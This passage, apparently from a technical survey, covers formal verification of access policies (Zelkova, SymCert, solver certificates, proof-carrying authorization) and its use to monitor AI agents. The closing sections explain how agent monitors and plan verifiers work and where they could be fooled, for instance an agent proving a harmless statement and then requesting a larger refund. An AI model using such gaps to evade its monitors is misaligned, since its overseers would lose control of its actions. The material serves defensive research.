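Barnett and colleagues built a tool that models how accounts pass on permissions and calls Zelkova for each individual policy. They compared it with the engine on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and the two agreed every time. They also compared both with a program that follows AWS's public documentation. This exposed two cases that the documentation had not covered, where a customer who relied on it to predict what a role could do would have been wrong. AWS has since corrected the documentation.

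### Whether formal guarantees are necessary here

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". The speaker had helped build a simplified version of Zelkova using an SMT solver. The talk also argued that a verification is only as strong as its specification, and that broad specifications are difficult to write when they must be expressed by comparing the permissiveness of two policies. It still encouraged companies to adopt such tools, with realistic expectations.

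The objection is reasonable for a short policy like the old version of rule A, where any reader can see the limit of 200. Backes and colleagues reply that the simpler methods fail on larger policies. Some AWS customers had written checks that search a policy for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard in the list of principals. These checks can miss violations because they don't fully account for what the policy means. Others had tried to list every possible request and quickly found there were too many.

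The Zelkova paper gives an example of two policies that a human reviewer could easily take for the same. Both let anyone send messages to a queue if the message's source is a particular topic. The second policy differs only in having the prefix `ForAllValues:` before the condition's operator. With this prefix, the condition also holds for a request that specifies no source, so anyone can write to the queue. Zelkova's built-in check reports that only the second policy is open to the world.

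The example shows the need for a tool that follows the exact meaning of the language. It doesn't quite show the need for a guarantee about all requests, since a good test generator would also have tried a request without a source. That guarantee matters most when someone is looking for an exception. An attacker who can influence an agent's tool calls can choose the arguments, and even a million harmless test requests don't rule out a harmful one.

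The objection about specifications is stronger. Customers don't have to write a specification to use Access Analyzer, but they still have to recognise when a finding reports access that they didn't intend to allow.

### SymCert: a verified analysis for Cedar

Cedar's designers restricted the language so that its policies translate into a decidable class of formulas, for which a solver can in principle always reach an answer. The translation is still easy to get wrong. SymCert is a framework written in Lean for building Cedar policy analyses and proving them correct.

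Torlak explains it through the "denies-all" analysis, which checks whether a policy denies every request. This is more useful than it sounds. To check that no refund above 200 gets through, an analyst can add a forbid rule for refunds of 200 or less and check that the resulting policy denies every refund. The analysis proceeds as follows:

1. The symbolic compiler translates each rule into a formula in which the request and the stored attributes are unknowns.
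2. The symbolic authorizer joins these formulas according to Cedar's decision rule, so that the result is true when the policy allows the request.
3. The hierarchy enforcer adds constraints that exclude impossible memberships, such as a team that contains itself.
4. An SMT solver looks for a solution. If there is none, the analysis reports that the policy denies everything.
5. If there is a solution, the counterexample extractor converts it into an ordinary Cedar request and entity store for which the policy allows the request.

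The compiler treats errors as separate from true and false, and the authorizer, like Cedar's engine, counts only rules that evaluate to true. The analysis should therefore catch the overflow problem with forbid rules, which Cedar's validator misses. A solver searching for an allowed refund above the limit would find an amount large enough to cause the overflow.

#### Infinite models and finite stores

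The extractor has to convert the solver's solutions into Cedar's data. A company's entity store contains finitely many tickets and teams, but in the formula, "the owner of a ticket" and "the ancestors of a team" are functions that have a value for every possible ticket or team identifier, and there are infinitely many of those.

A constraint that no entity may be its own ancestor would have to cover all of these entities, and formulas that quantify over every entity can make a solver time out or stop without an answer. The enforcer therefore applies the constraint only to the entities that the policy can reach, which Torlak calls the policy's footprint. This keeps the formula decidable, but the solver can return nonsense about every other entity. In Torlak's example, a policy lets users take introductory courses in the category "CS". The solver returns a course in that category, but its solution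 also makes the category "All" an ancestor of every category, including itself.

The extractor first repairs the solution by keeping the ancestors of every entity in the footprint and giving all other entities no ancestors. This removes the cycle at "All" without affecting the policy's decision. Solvers describe a function as a short table of values with a default for everything else, so the extractor can then cut the infinite solution down to a finite store by keeping only the entities that appear in the policy, the request or these tables. This step is needed to prove that each reported violation corresponds to a possible request and store.

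#### How the proof works

The central theorem about the compiler is that a formula gives the same result as Cedar's evaluator gives for the original rule, whatever values the solver assigns to the unknowns. Cedar's developers first tried to prove this directly in the language Dafny. The proof reached about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar, broke easily, and had no reusable parts.

Torlak instead splits the theorem into two properties. With the test `context.amount <= 200`, they work like this:

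- **Interpretability.** Compiling the test with an unknown amount gives the formula a ≤ 200, which becomes "true" when a is 150. Setting the amount to 150 first and compiling afterwards must give the same result.
- **Reducibility.** Once no unknowns remain, the compiler's output must match the result of Cedar's evaluator, which here is also "true".

In symbols, with e for a Cedar expression, E for an environment that contains unknowns, and I for the solver's assignment of values to them:

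> value of compile(e, E) under I = compile(e, E with the values from I) = Cedar's result for e on those values

The first equality follows from interpretability and the second from reducibility. The Lean proof that combines them is four lines long. SymCert builds every formula from small functions that have both properties, so the proofs about those functions are reused for the authorizer, the enforcer and the extractor.

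For the denies-all analysis, these results lead to two theorems:

If the solver is correct, the analysis is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the analysis reports that the policy denies everything, the policy denies every request on every well-formed store that fits the schema. Completeness means that if the analysis returns a counterexample, it is well formed, fits the schema, and is a request that the policy allows.

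A store is well formed if no entity is its own ancestor, all indirect memberships are recorded, and every entity that the policy, the request or the store refers to exists in it. Suppose a company uses the version of rule A with a broad permit rule and a forbid rule, and the application does not load ticket 4471 into the store. For a refund of 150, the engine fails to read `resource.owner`, skips the forbid rule and lets the agent send the money to anyone. The theorem does not cover this case because the store is not well formed, so the application must load everything the rules refer to.

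#### Effort and results

SymCert has 2,239 lines of models and 21,747 lines of proofs. They took 663 hours of work, about three quarters of it on the proofs. This work makes new analyses quick to add. Torlak modelled and proved five in one working day, in 551 lines. Besides denies-all, they check whether a policy allows everything, whether one policy allows everything that another does, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether two policies share no allowed requests.

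Developers have also kept the proofs up to date with the language. When Cedar gained types for dates and durations, a developer new to Lean extended SymCert in eight days. Writing the proofs during development also exposed subtle bugs, mainly in the code that simplifies formulas and in the treatment of errors.

Torlak ran a demonstration tool on the eight example applications that Cedar's developers have published, each with 2 to 15 rules. For each application, the median time was under 20 milliseconds to generate a query and under 40 to solve it. The tool found likely mistakes in three of the eight. Some rules were redundant, and others had no effect because another rule already covered the same requests. None of these granted access that should have been denied, but they show that even Cedar's own developers can misjudge how rules combine in a small policy.

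AWS's production service runs a Rust rewrite of the analyses, not the proved Lean code. Its developers compare the two versions in daily random tests, as they do for Cedar's engine. Users of the open-source tool can run the Lean version directly.

### Certificates for the solver's answers

Both of SymCert's theorems assume that the solver is correct. SymCert uses cvc5, the successor to CVC4, and the 566 lines of Lean that deal with the solver have no proof. If the solver returns a counterexample, anyone can run it through Cedar's evaluator to see whether the policy allows the request. But a guarantee depends on the solver answering that no counterexample exists, and the evaluator can't check that answer.

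*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes serious defects in five solvers. Four, including Z3, incorrectly reported that a problem had no solution. The fifth produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given. Running several solvers, as Zelkova does, gives no protection if the first answer is accepted, because any of them could then produce a false guarantee.

A certificate is a record of the solver's reasoning that a much smaller program can check. For the comparison between the repaired refund rule and the old one, it could contain these steps:

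1. The repaired rule allows the request, so the recipient is the owner, and the amount is either at most 100 or at most 200 with approval.
2. The old rule does not allow the request, so the amount is above 200 or the recipient is not the owner.
3. By steps 1 and 2, the amount is above 200.
4. By arithmetic, an amount above 200 is neither at most 100 nor at most 200.
5. Steps 1, 3 and 4 contradict each other, so no such request exists.

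Each step in the solver's proof names the earlier steps it uses, so the checker can confirm that each step follows without searching. As with Lean's tactics and kernel, a correct checker rejects any mistaken step in the proof.

Lean can serve as the checker. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that translates a cvc5 proof step by step into a Lean proof and submits the result to Lean's kernel. The tool supports about 200 of the more than 662 inference rules in cvc5's proof format. On standard test problems in the areas it supports, cvc5 produced 21,595 proofs and Lean-SMT verified 15,271 of them, or 71%. Ethos, a conventional checker written in C++, verified 98%. Some of these proofs contained holes, steps that cvc5 had left unjustified. Without these proofs, the figures fall to 65% for Lean-SMT and 84% for Ethos.

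Philipp took another approach, in which AI agents extended Z3 to write certificates and built the checkers for them. One checker comes from the proof assistant Isabelle. The other is a faster Rust program that the agents proved correct with Verus, a verification tool that itself relies on Z3. The system certified all 3,726 solver answers that Verus needed to verify 20 programs, including the checkers.

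Checking those 3,726 answers took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus's original run. Lean-SMT usually takes less than ten times as long as Ethos to check a proof. Even a tenfold slowdown would hardly matter for policy analysis, because policy queries take milliseconds to solve and a company needs to repeat the analysis only when the policy or schema changes.

Coverage is a bigger obstacle. Cedar's formulas combine five kinds of data, and neither system handles all of them:

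| Kind of data | Use in Cedar's formulas | Mohamed and colleagues | Philipp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterpreted functions | Looking up attributes and ancestors | Yes | Yes |
| Bit vectors | Whole numbers, such as amounts | Planned | Yes, with a separate checker |
| Algebraic data types | Records and references to entities | Not in the tested areas | Yes |
| Strings | Identifiers, names and patterns | Planned | Not listed |
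| Finite sets | Membership in teams and folders | Not in the tested areas | Not listed |

Strings matter most for Zelkova, whose formulas consist largely of text comparisons. cvc5's proof format includes rules for strings, and Ethos reads that format, so a company could try to check such proofs today. It would have to trust Ethos and its definitions of the rules instead of Lean's kernel. Verified tools for string problems are at an early stage. *Certified Symbolic Finite Transducers* (2025) develops some of the necessary components in a proof assistant and identifies only one earlier formalization of the kind of automata it uses.

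A certificate also covers only the formula as the checker parses it. During Philipp's project, a reviewer constructed a symbol that two of the system's parsers read differently, which led the system to certify a false claim. The agents then fixed the fault. Philipp's parsers now accept only the kind of input that Verus produces, so they would have to be extended to read Cedar's formulas.

Rule A is closer to full certification than most policies. It compares an amount with a limit and one customer with another, without using text patterns or team membership. A rule that lets the agent open any file named `*.pdf` in a team's folder uses both, and a company still has to trust the solver's "no solution" result for it.

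## Proof-carrying authorization: requests submitted with a proof

In proof-carrying authorization, the requester finds a proof that the policy allows the request, and the server only checks it, just as a small program can check a solver's certificate without repeating the solver's search. Appel and Felten proposed this approach in *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (1999) for networks in which several organizations each hold part of a policy.

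### Why the requester searches

Earlier systems had to keep their rules simple enough for the server to decide every request. The designers of Taos, a distributed operating system, started with an expressive logic for reasoning about who had said what, but implemented only a decidable part of it.

Appel and Felten kept the expressive logic, a higher-order logic that allows claims about all statements at once, such as "for every statement F, if Alice's key signed F, then Alice accepts F". Each organization can define its own kind of delegation in this logic and prove its own rules as lemmas. A server that has never seen these definitions can check the lemmas, and it has to trust only the basic rules, which take 46 lines (plus about a dozen for arithmetic). But the logic is undecidable, so a server that searched for a proof might never find out whether one exists.

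Checking a proof remains easy because the work grows only in proportion to the proof's length, as Garg (2007) notes in *An Introduction to Proof-Carrying Authorization*. He also argues that requesters usually know why they should have access. In his example, a user may read a file as the system's administrator, as its owner, or with the owner's permission. The user knows which reason applies, while the server would have to try all three. Three lookups take a computer almost no time, so the argument is stronger when the reason is a chain of statements from several organizations, because the server may not know whose statements to collect.

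### Statements and delegation

An authorization logic has an operator, "says", that expresses what principals state. "A says P" means that A has stated P, or that P follows from other things A accepts. Fredrikson explains why this is useful in *Lecture Notes on Distributed Authorization*, using the doors of a research institute at Carnegie Mellon University as an example. The operator lets an administrator write a single rule that opens a room to anyone the room's owner says is their student, so the administrator doesn't have to keep track of which of about 100 graduate students works for which professor.

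No rule of the logic leads from "A says P" to P. If Mallory says that the company should refund him 5,000, it follows only that Mallory says so. For his word to count, someone with authority must have said that it does. Appel and Felten define an operator for this:

> A controls P means: (A says P) → P

To delegate a permission, one principal says that another controls it. A broader operator passes on everything:

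> A speaksfor B means: for every statement P, (A says P) → (B says P)

A manager who let a support agent "speak for" her would give it all her rights, so she should instead use "controls" to limit it to refunds.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a shop's payment server requires a proof of "Shop says R", where R states that a refund of 150 to Dana on ticket 4471 may go ahead. The shop accepts any refund that the manager approves, the manager has delegated refunds to the agent, and the agent requests this one. The proof needs three rules:

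- **Instance.** From "A says: for every x, P(x)", infer "A says P(c)" for any particular c.
- **Unit.** From P, infer "A says P" for any principal A.
- **Consequence.** From "A says (P → Q)" and "A says P", infer "A says Q".

The unit rule may look odd, since the manager may never have heard of P. But it applies only when P already has a proof, and the logic treats every principal as accepting whatever has one. The complete derivation is:

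| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop says: for every refund x, (Manager says x) → x | The shop's own policy |
| 2 | Manager says: for every refund x, (Agent says x) → x | Certificate signed by the manager |
| 3 | Agent says R | Request signed by the agent |
| 4 | Manager says ((Agent says R) → R) | Instance, from 2 |
| 5 | Manager says (Agent says R) | Unit, from 3 |
| 6 | Manager says R | Consequence, from 4 and 5 |
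| 7 | Shop says ((Manager says R) → R) | Instance, from 1 |
| 8 | Shop says (Manager says R) | Unit, from 6 |
| 9 | Shop says R | Consequence, from 7 and 8 |

The server checks each of steps 4 to 9 against the rule listed for that step. It needs no prior record of the agent, because its own policy mentions only the manager.

The first three steps are premises. One is the server's own policy, which it already knows, and it checks the other two by verifying digital signatures. A further rule turns a valid signature by key k on statement P into "k says P". A signature identifies a key rather than a person, so the full proof also needs a statement that a particular key belongs to the manager. A certification authority can sign that statement if the server's policy trusts it to say who owns a key. In a similar example from Appel and Felten, a user named Alice reads a file. The proof has five premises,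 three from the server's policy and two from signatures, and Alice sends an 84-word theorem with a 123-word proof. Appel and Felten measured the size of proofs but not the time to find or check them.

The manager can apply the limit in rule A by restricting her certificate to refunds of at most 200. The proof then needs an extra step showing that 150 is at most 200. Proving that Dana owns the ticket requires another premise, signed by whoever keeps the ticket records. The signature establishes who made that statement, but the record could still be wrong.

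With these rules the agent can also pass its permission on. If it signs "for every refund x, (Helper says x) → x", then "Agent says R" follows from the helper's request for R, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Appel and Felten show how to prevent this with a stricter operator, "says directly", which holds only if the principal's own key signed the statement. If the manager's certificate uses this operator, the helper's request fails, although the agent could still sign requests on the helper's behalf.

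### Access control for web pages

Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2002), in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, built a working system on this idea. In their example, a professor puts exam answers online for students of the course CS101, who may read them after 8 p.m. A student, Alice, requests the page at 9 p.m. A proxy, which is a program on her computer that holds her key, finds the proof:

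1. The server replies with the statement to prove, which says that Alice may read this page in this session. Including the session prevents anyone from reusing an old proof in another one.
2. The proxy signs the request with Alice's key and tries to prove the statement, but it doesn't know the policy.
3. The proxy asks the server who may read the page. The server sends a signed rule that admits anyone on the registrar's CS101 list after 8 p.m.
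4. The proxy estimates the time on the server's clock and tries again. It fails because nothing connects Alice to the list.
5. The registrar's key comes with a web address. There the proxy finds a signed statement that Alice is taking CS101 until the end of the semester.
6. The proxy completes the proof and sends it. The server checks it and returns the page.

The server rejects any statement the client sends without a derivation. Otherwise, a dishonest client could send an axiom that asserts exactly what it was supposed to prove, and the proof checker would accept it. The server itself adds the axioms about signatures and the current time, after verifying them.

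Bauer and his co-authors measured how long a user waits for a page in a simpler version of this example, without the time condition:

| Situation | Time |
|---|---|
| The page has no access control | 50 ms |
| The user has a valid session from an earlier proof | 175 ms |
| The proxy has all the facts but needs a new proof | 600 ms |
| The proxy has to fetch one fact | 989 ms |
| Neither side has stored anything | 3,219 ms |

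In the 600-millisecond case, the proxy spent 270 milliseconds constructing the proof, and the request itself took 330. That request took about 155 milliseconds longer than one with a valid session, probably mostly because the proof had to be sent and checked. Missing credentials would add more time, about 600 milliseconds for each further link in a chain of delegations, because the proxy has to fetch a statement and try again after each failed attempt.

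Searching also slowed as the proxy collected more facts. The researchers thought their general-purpose prover was more than ten times slower than necessary, and today's computers are much faster than those of 2002. But a faster prover wouldn't remove the delay of fetching statements from other organizations one after another.

### Expiry, revocation and private rules

A signed statement remains valid after circumstances change. The manager can limit the damage by giving her delegation an end date, T:

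> Manager says (now < T → for every refund x, (Agent says x) → x)

The statement permits nothing after T. The requester has to prove that T hasn't passed on the server's clock, but the requester can't read that clock directly, so the web proxy guesses the time. If the guess is wrong, the server rejects the proof and the proxy has to adjust its guess. The web server also remembers successful proofs to save time, so it has to recheck any premises that could have expired.

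Revocation is harder because the agent keeps its copy of the certificate. The manager can sign a second certificate that cancels the first, but the agent chooses which statements go into its proof and can leave the cancellation out. Appel and Felten therefore make the delegation conditional on its not having been revoked. The manager regularly signs a complete list of revoked statements, valid for a short time, and the agent needs a current list to complete its proof. If each list lasts an hour, an agent that loses its permission may be able to keep making refunds for up to an hour. Shorter periods reduce this risk, but the manager has to sign lists more often.

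Because the requester controls the premises, policies also can't use ordinary prohibitions. They must be monotonic, meaning that adding a statement never takes a permission away. *Code-Carrying Authorization*, by Maffeis, Abadi and colleagues, sets the same requirement for a related design in which requesters send code that performs the checks instead of a proof. Cedar's forbid rules are not monotonic, but they work because the engine has the whole policy and can confirm that no forbid rule applies. With proof-carrying authorization, somebody the server trusts would have to sign a statement that none applies.

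Requesters need to know the rules to prove that they comply, but an organization may want to keep some rules private. Appel and Felten suggest telling each client only the rules relevant to it. The web system does this one directory at a time. A client must prove that it may enter a directory before the server reveals the rules for the files inside. The server also sends the same kind of challenge whether or not a file exists, so the challenge doesn't reveal which files are there. But a client that can enter the directory still learns who may read a file, even if the client can't read it.

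### Doors, files and scripts

The doors in Fredrikson's example belong to a system called Grey. *Device-enabled authorization in the grey system* (Bauer, Garriss and colleagues, 2005) describes equipping more than 65 doors on two floors so that people could open them with their phones. According to Fredrikson, the phone constructs the proof and the door checks it. Phones can also store proofs for doors that their owners open often. He gives the example of a student who has to collect exam papers from his professor's office. The proof's premises are the administrator's rule, a record that the professor owns the room, and the professor's statement that this is his student.

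If the professor hasn't made that statement, no search will find a proof. *Grey*, Bauer's talk about the system of that name, explains that users can change their policies at any time, including when someone's attempt to open a door would otherwise fail. About 30 people were using Grey every day for office doors and computer logins. When a credential is missing, a person then has to decide whether to supply it, and that person may be unavailable or may agree without much thought. *Lessons learned from the deployment of a smartphone-based access-control system* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2007), a study of a trial, reports failures, misunderstandings and unintended uses.

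Programs open files far more often than people open doors, so the time proofs take matters more in a file system. *A Proof-Carrying File System* (Garg and Pfenning, 2009) combines proofs with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that grant access to a resource. Existing programs can still use the file system, and its rules can depend on the time and the system state. Garg and Pfenning also proved that capabilities enforce the policy correctly.

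Chaudhuri and Garg concede in *PCAL* that proof-carrying authorization "substantially increases the burden of the user", who has to supply the proofs. A script may contain many commands that need permission, and its author may not know in advance which files it will touch. PCAL is a scripting language that automates finding the proofs for systems such as Garg and Pfenning's. Its compiler tries to find the necessary proofs before the script runs, and when it can't find one, it inserts a command that searches for the proof at run time.

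In their example, a script copies every file in a folder to a temporary directory and updates the timestamps of log files. The policy lets anyone write to the temporary directory. Anyone who can read a folder can also read the files in it and write to its logs. The script needs four kinds of permission:

- It must read the folder. The compiler can't prove that the user may do this, so the script searches for a proof when it runs.
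- It must write to the log files, read each original and write each copy. If the user can read the folder, all of this follows from the policy. The compiler proves it once, with placeholders for the file names, and the script fills them in for each file.

Chaudhuri and Garg prove that, if the policy does not change between compilation and execution, a compiled script can fail only because its user lacks a permission, never because someone forgot to supply a proof. The theorem also assumes that the prover finds a proof whenever one exists and that no command in the script invalidates a fact that a proof depends on. This last assumption could easily fail for a script that moves or deletes files. Chaudhuri and Garg acknowledge that it may seem too strong, but say that weaker versions are enough for particular programs. They tested the compiler on the file system but give no timings.

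### Connecting incompatible logics

Appel and Felten hoped that a common higher-order logic would let different systems work together. Bauer, Jia and colleagues (2009), in *xDomain*, argue that a common logic restricts the design of those systems too much, because every logic defined inside it inherits its basic axioms. They propose a much smaller shared interface. In their example, the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) opens a document to anyone whom Carnegie Mellon (CMU) admits, even though the two institutions use different logics.

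CMU could just sign a statement for each request saying that Bob may open the document. It would then have to run an online service to answer these requests, and ACM would have no record of why CMU had admitted him. The researchers instead introduce a new kind of statement:

> seal(K, H, F) means: F has a proof in the logic published by the owner of key K, whose definition has the hash H

When ACM's checker reaches a sealed part of Bob's proof, it downloads the file that defines CMU's logic and verifies the file's signature and hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then starts a fresh checker with CMU's rules, so neither institution's rules can affect the other's part of the proof. Checking the whole proof took 77 milliseconds on a desktop computer, including the time to fetch the definitions over a local network. Finding such proofs automatically was only a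 proposal, in which Bob's computer would run a prover from each institution and ACM's prover would pass the sealed parts to CMU's.

ACM receives a record it can inspect to determine who was responsible if something goes wrong. But it has to trust CMU's logic as well as CMU's decisions, because a faulty rule in that logic could grant access by mistake. ACM could examine the logic by hand or ask for a machine-checked proof that it is sound.

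CMU's logic in this example also supports single-use credentials, which a shop could use for rule C, at most one refund per ticket. A copy of a valid proof is also valid, so the proof alone can't show whether the credential has been used before. A separate "ratifying agency" has to sign a statement that the credential is unused, so it must keep a reliable record of past uses.

### Why large systems evaluate policies instead

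The engines behind IAM and Cedar evaluate the policy themselves, so requesters don't submit proofs. Garg argued in 2007 that systems in which the monitor does the reasoning were "either impractical or restricted to very simple policies". He based this on worst-case complexity, since deciding requests is NP-complete even in simple propositional logic and undecidable in the logic he used. The load that IAM's engine handles shows that at least one very large system of this kind is practical. IAM and Cedar are restricted, as he predicted, but companies still write long and complicated policies in them.

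One explanation is that most policies never needed the extra expressive power. The web system offers some support for this, since its server accepted proofs in an undecidable logic but its proxy used a restricted set of rules for which the proof search always ended. The xDomain paper reports that the need to generate proofs automatically led others to look for a balance between expressiveness and decidability. This produced several simpler logics, each of which covered many useful cases but not all.

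Another possible reason is the wish to analyse policies. Appel and Felten conceded that a simple, decidable logic makes it easier to prove that there is no way for Alice to access a particular file. Neither a proof submitted with a request nor a failed search for one can establish this kind of claim. Zelkova and SymCert answer such questions for IAM and Cedar. The evidence for this reason is direct for Cedar, since its designers restricted the language partly to make this analysis possible, but weaker for IAM, whose policies are harder to analyse.

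The burden on users probably mattered too, but the evidence for all of these explanations comes from designers writing about their own systems rather than from organizations that tried both approaches, so the reasons remain open to dispute. IAM's success is also weak evidence about the setting for which Appel and Felten designed their system. Amazon runs the engine and stores the policies, so it can usually gather what it needs for a decision. The payment server in the refund example had no record of the agent and couldn't make a decision without the manager's signed delegation.

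## What a proof would add for an agent's action

Most monitors for AI agents already have the information that the payment server lacked. The company that runs the agent usually also writes the policy and keeps the ticket records, so its monitor can check whether an action complies without being given a proof. Several recent proposals would still require a proof before an agent may act.

### The premises of the argument

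*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) makes the fullest case. In its design, two parties agree on a formal contract, and the agent submits each tool call with a Lean proof that the call complies with the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The paper argues that the parties don't need to write a permission policy that anticipates every situation, because the agent justifies one action at a time.

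The argument for such proofs has four premises:

1. The checker, not the agent, determines the statement that needs a proof.
2. The policy and the facts are formal, so the statement has one exact meaning.
3. Finding the proof is harder than checking it, so it makes sense to leave the search to the agent.
4. The system executes exactly the action that the proof describes.

If an agent could choose which statement to prove, it could choose an easy one. For example, it might prove that the policy allows a refund of 50 and then request 5,000. The Airlock therefore derives the statement itself from the contract, a model of what each tool can do, and the data the agent can see.

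The checker must also restrict what a proof may assume, because Lean's placeholder `sorry` can stand in for a missing proof of any statement. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) therefore lists the axioms each certificate depends on. A certificate is valid only if the kernel accepts it and the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms and any others the certificate openly declares. But the paper's simplified Lean definition makes an action's precondition a field of the certificate itself, so a certificate with the precondition "true" would also pass the kernel. The checker must therefore confirm that the precondition is the company's rule.

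Rule A is a formal policy, but many instructions to agents are not. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example "do not share sensitive data", where the meaning of "sensitive" depends on the context. For questions like whether a hotel suits a family, Ciliberto and his co-authors let the parties agree in advance on an "expert", such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, and treat its recorded rating as the truth. The resulting formal statement is about the rating, not the hotel itself.

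The software around the checker determines whether the system executes the action that the proof covers. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every instant, whatever the agent does, but they assume that the Airlock runs as specified and that their models cover everything the tools can do.

### Proving rule A and evaluating it

The premise about search is the one that ordinary permission rules fail. The Airlock's designers compare the agent's task to solving a puzzle, which takes much longer than checking the solution. Rule A is not that kind of puzzle. With customers identified by number, it looks like this in Lean:

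```
def ruleA (amount recipient owner : Nat) : Bool :=
  amount ≤ 200 && recipient == owner

theorem refund_allowed : ruleA 150 31 31 = true := rfl
```

The first two lines define the rule as a program that returns true or false. The last line states that it returns "true" for a refund of 150 to customer 31, Dana, on a ticket that she owns. The proof is the single word `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which claims that both sides of the equation are the same once computed. To check this, Lean's kernel does the following:

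1. It replaces `ruleA 150 31 31` with the definition, `150 ≤ 200 && 31 == 31`.
2. It computes `150 ≤ 200`, which gives true.
3. It computes `31 == 31`, which also gives true.
4. It combines the two results into "true", which matches the right side, and accepts the proof.

A monitor that evaluates rule A makes the same two comparisons. For a refund of 250, the left side evaluates to "false" and the kernel rejects the proof. The agent contributes only the word `rfl`, which the monitor could generate.

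The same reasoning applies to any policy that a program can always decide once it has the full request and the facts. Cedar's Lean model is such a program, so in principle Lean's kernel could confirm an "allow" by running it. An overseer who distrusts the compiled engine might want this, since it would replace Lean's compiler with the kernel in the trusted computing base. But the monitor can set up this check without the agent. Accepting Lean code from the agent would add a risk, because a malicious proof might exploit a bug in the kernel, like the one from July 2026.

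Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a policy engine can enforce only rules simple enough to decide immediately, whereas their contracts can contain any precise statement. Their travel example needs only rules of the simpler kind. Given complete records, the Airlock could compare the total spending with 2,000, the passport's recipients with an approved list, and each rating with 7. The proofs in their sample session, which they call schematic, are one-line calls to Lean's automation. Several use `decide`, a tactic that evaluates a statement to check whether it is true.

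*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) is also inspired by programs that carry proofs, but its agent doesn't supply a proof. The agent outputs an action in a fixed format, and an SMT solver looks for values that satisfy the current state, the action and the safety rules together. The paper treats a solution as an "unforgeable proof" that the action is consistent with the rules. If the state and the action specify every value, the solver only checks those values against the rules. If a value is left unspecified, a solution shows only that some value would comply. For a refund of unspecified amount, the solver could return 10 even though the agent might then pay 5,000. To prove that every amount complies, the solver would have to search for a violation and find none.

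### A plan to refund three tickets

Evaluation needs a complete request, and a plan may contain values that nobody knows yet. Suppose the support agent has to refund three tickets and will read the amounts from the ticket records as it goes. It proposes this plan:

```
for t in [4471, 4472, 4473]:
    ticket = read_ticket(t)
    refund(t, ticket.amount, ticket.owner)
```

The monitor can't evaluate rule A yet, because `ticket.amount` has no value. It can, however, ask for a proof that covers every value. With *a* for the amount and *o* for the owner, the statement is:

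> for every a and o: a ≤ 200 and o = o

The recipient test has become "o = o", which is always true, because the plan takes the recipient from the ticket's own record. But the limit fails for a = 201, so the statement has no proof. The agent can repair the plan with a guard, a test that determines whether the refund happens:

```
for t in [4471, 4472, 4473]:
    ticket = read_ticket(t)
    if ticket.amount <= 200:
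        refund(t, ticket.amount, ticket.owner)
    else:
        ask_supervisor(t)
```

The plan now reaches the refund only when the guard is true, so the statement becomes:

> for every a and o: if a ≤ 200, then a ≤ 200 and o = o

In Lean, the proof is `fun a o h => ⟨h, rfl⟩`. Here `h` is the evidence that a ≤ 200, which the guard supplies and the proof passes on. This one proof covers all three tickets and every possible amount, rather than the single case that an evaluation covers. It assumes that `read_ticket` returns the recorded owner and that nobody changes the record before the refund.

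Suppose the amounts are 120, 180 and 260. With the first plan, a monitor that evaluates each call would allow two refunds and block the third. The agent would comply with rule A but stop partway through the job. The proof for the second plan establishes, before any money moves, that rule A will never block one of its refunds, which an overseer can't learn by evaluating the first call. If the company wants to refund all three tickets or none, the agent can write a plan that reads and tests all the amounts before it pays anything.

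### Systems that verify plans

The agent doesn't have to write the proof for such a plan. Once the guard is there, a solver can find the rest. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, divide the work in this way. A language model writes a plan as a graph, in which guards determine which step comes next. Dafny, the verification language that Amazon used for its IAM engine, then tries to prove the plan correct before any tool runs. For each tool call, it has to establish that:

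> everything known at this point, together with the guard, implies the tool's precondition

The system takes its known facts from earlier guards and from descriptions of what earlier tools return. It also checks that the guards cover every case, so that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through the plan follows the rules about sequences of calls. In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight reservation checks whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours but not whether any of the flights has already happened. The verifier rejects the plan, and the model has to repair it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, 2026) uses a model checker, a program that explores every state of a finite model, and gives the agent a counterexample when a plan fails.

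Verifying a plan can also enforce rules that require an action. For example, one benchmark requires agents to read a file back after writing to it. A monitor can block a forbidden call, but it has nothing to block when the agent omits a required one. The verifier can check that every successful path through the plan includes that read.

He and colleagues tested their system with four models on 207 tasks, and no run violated the formal rules. The proofs alone did not achieve this. On the 50 airline tasks, the researchers added the system's parts one at a time and counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without a violation:

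| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With verification and reusable sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With a run-time monitor as well | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying plans did not prevent every violation, because the model could depart from a plan while carrying it out and some plans did not pass verification within the allowed number of attempts. The monitor stopped the remaining violations by checking each call against the same formal rules. Success also rose when the researchers added the monitor, and they credit the plan with helping the agent recover after a blocked call. That may be right, but none of the four configurations combined the monitor with an unverified plan, so the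 experiment can't separate the value of the proof from that of having a plan. The full system also cost about four times as much per airline task as GPT-5.4-mini without safeguards (12.5 cents compared with 3.1), mainly because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

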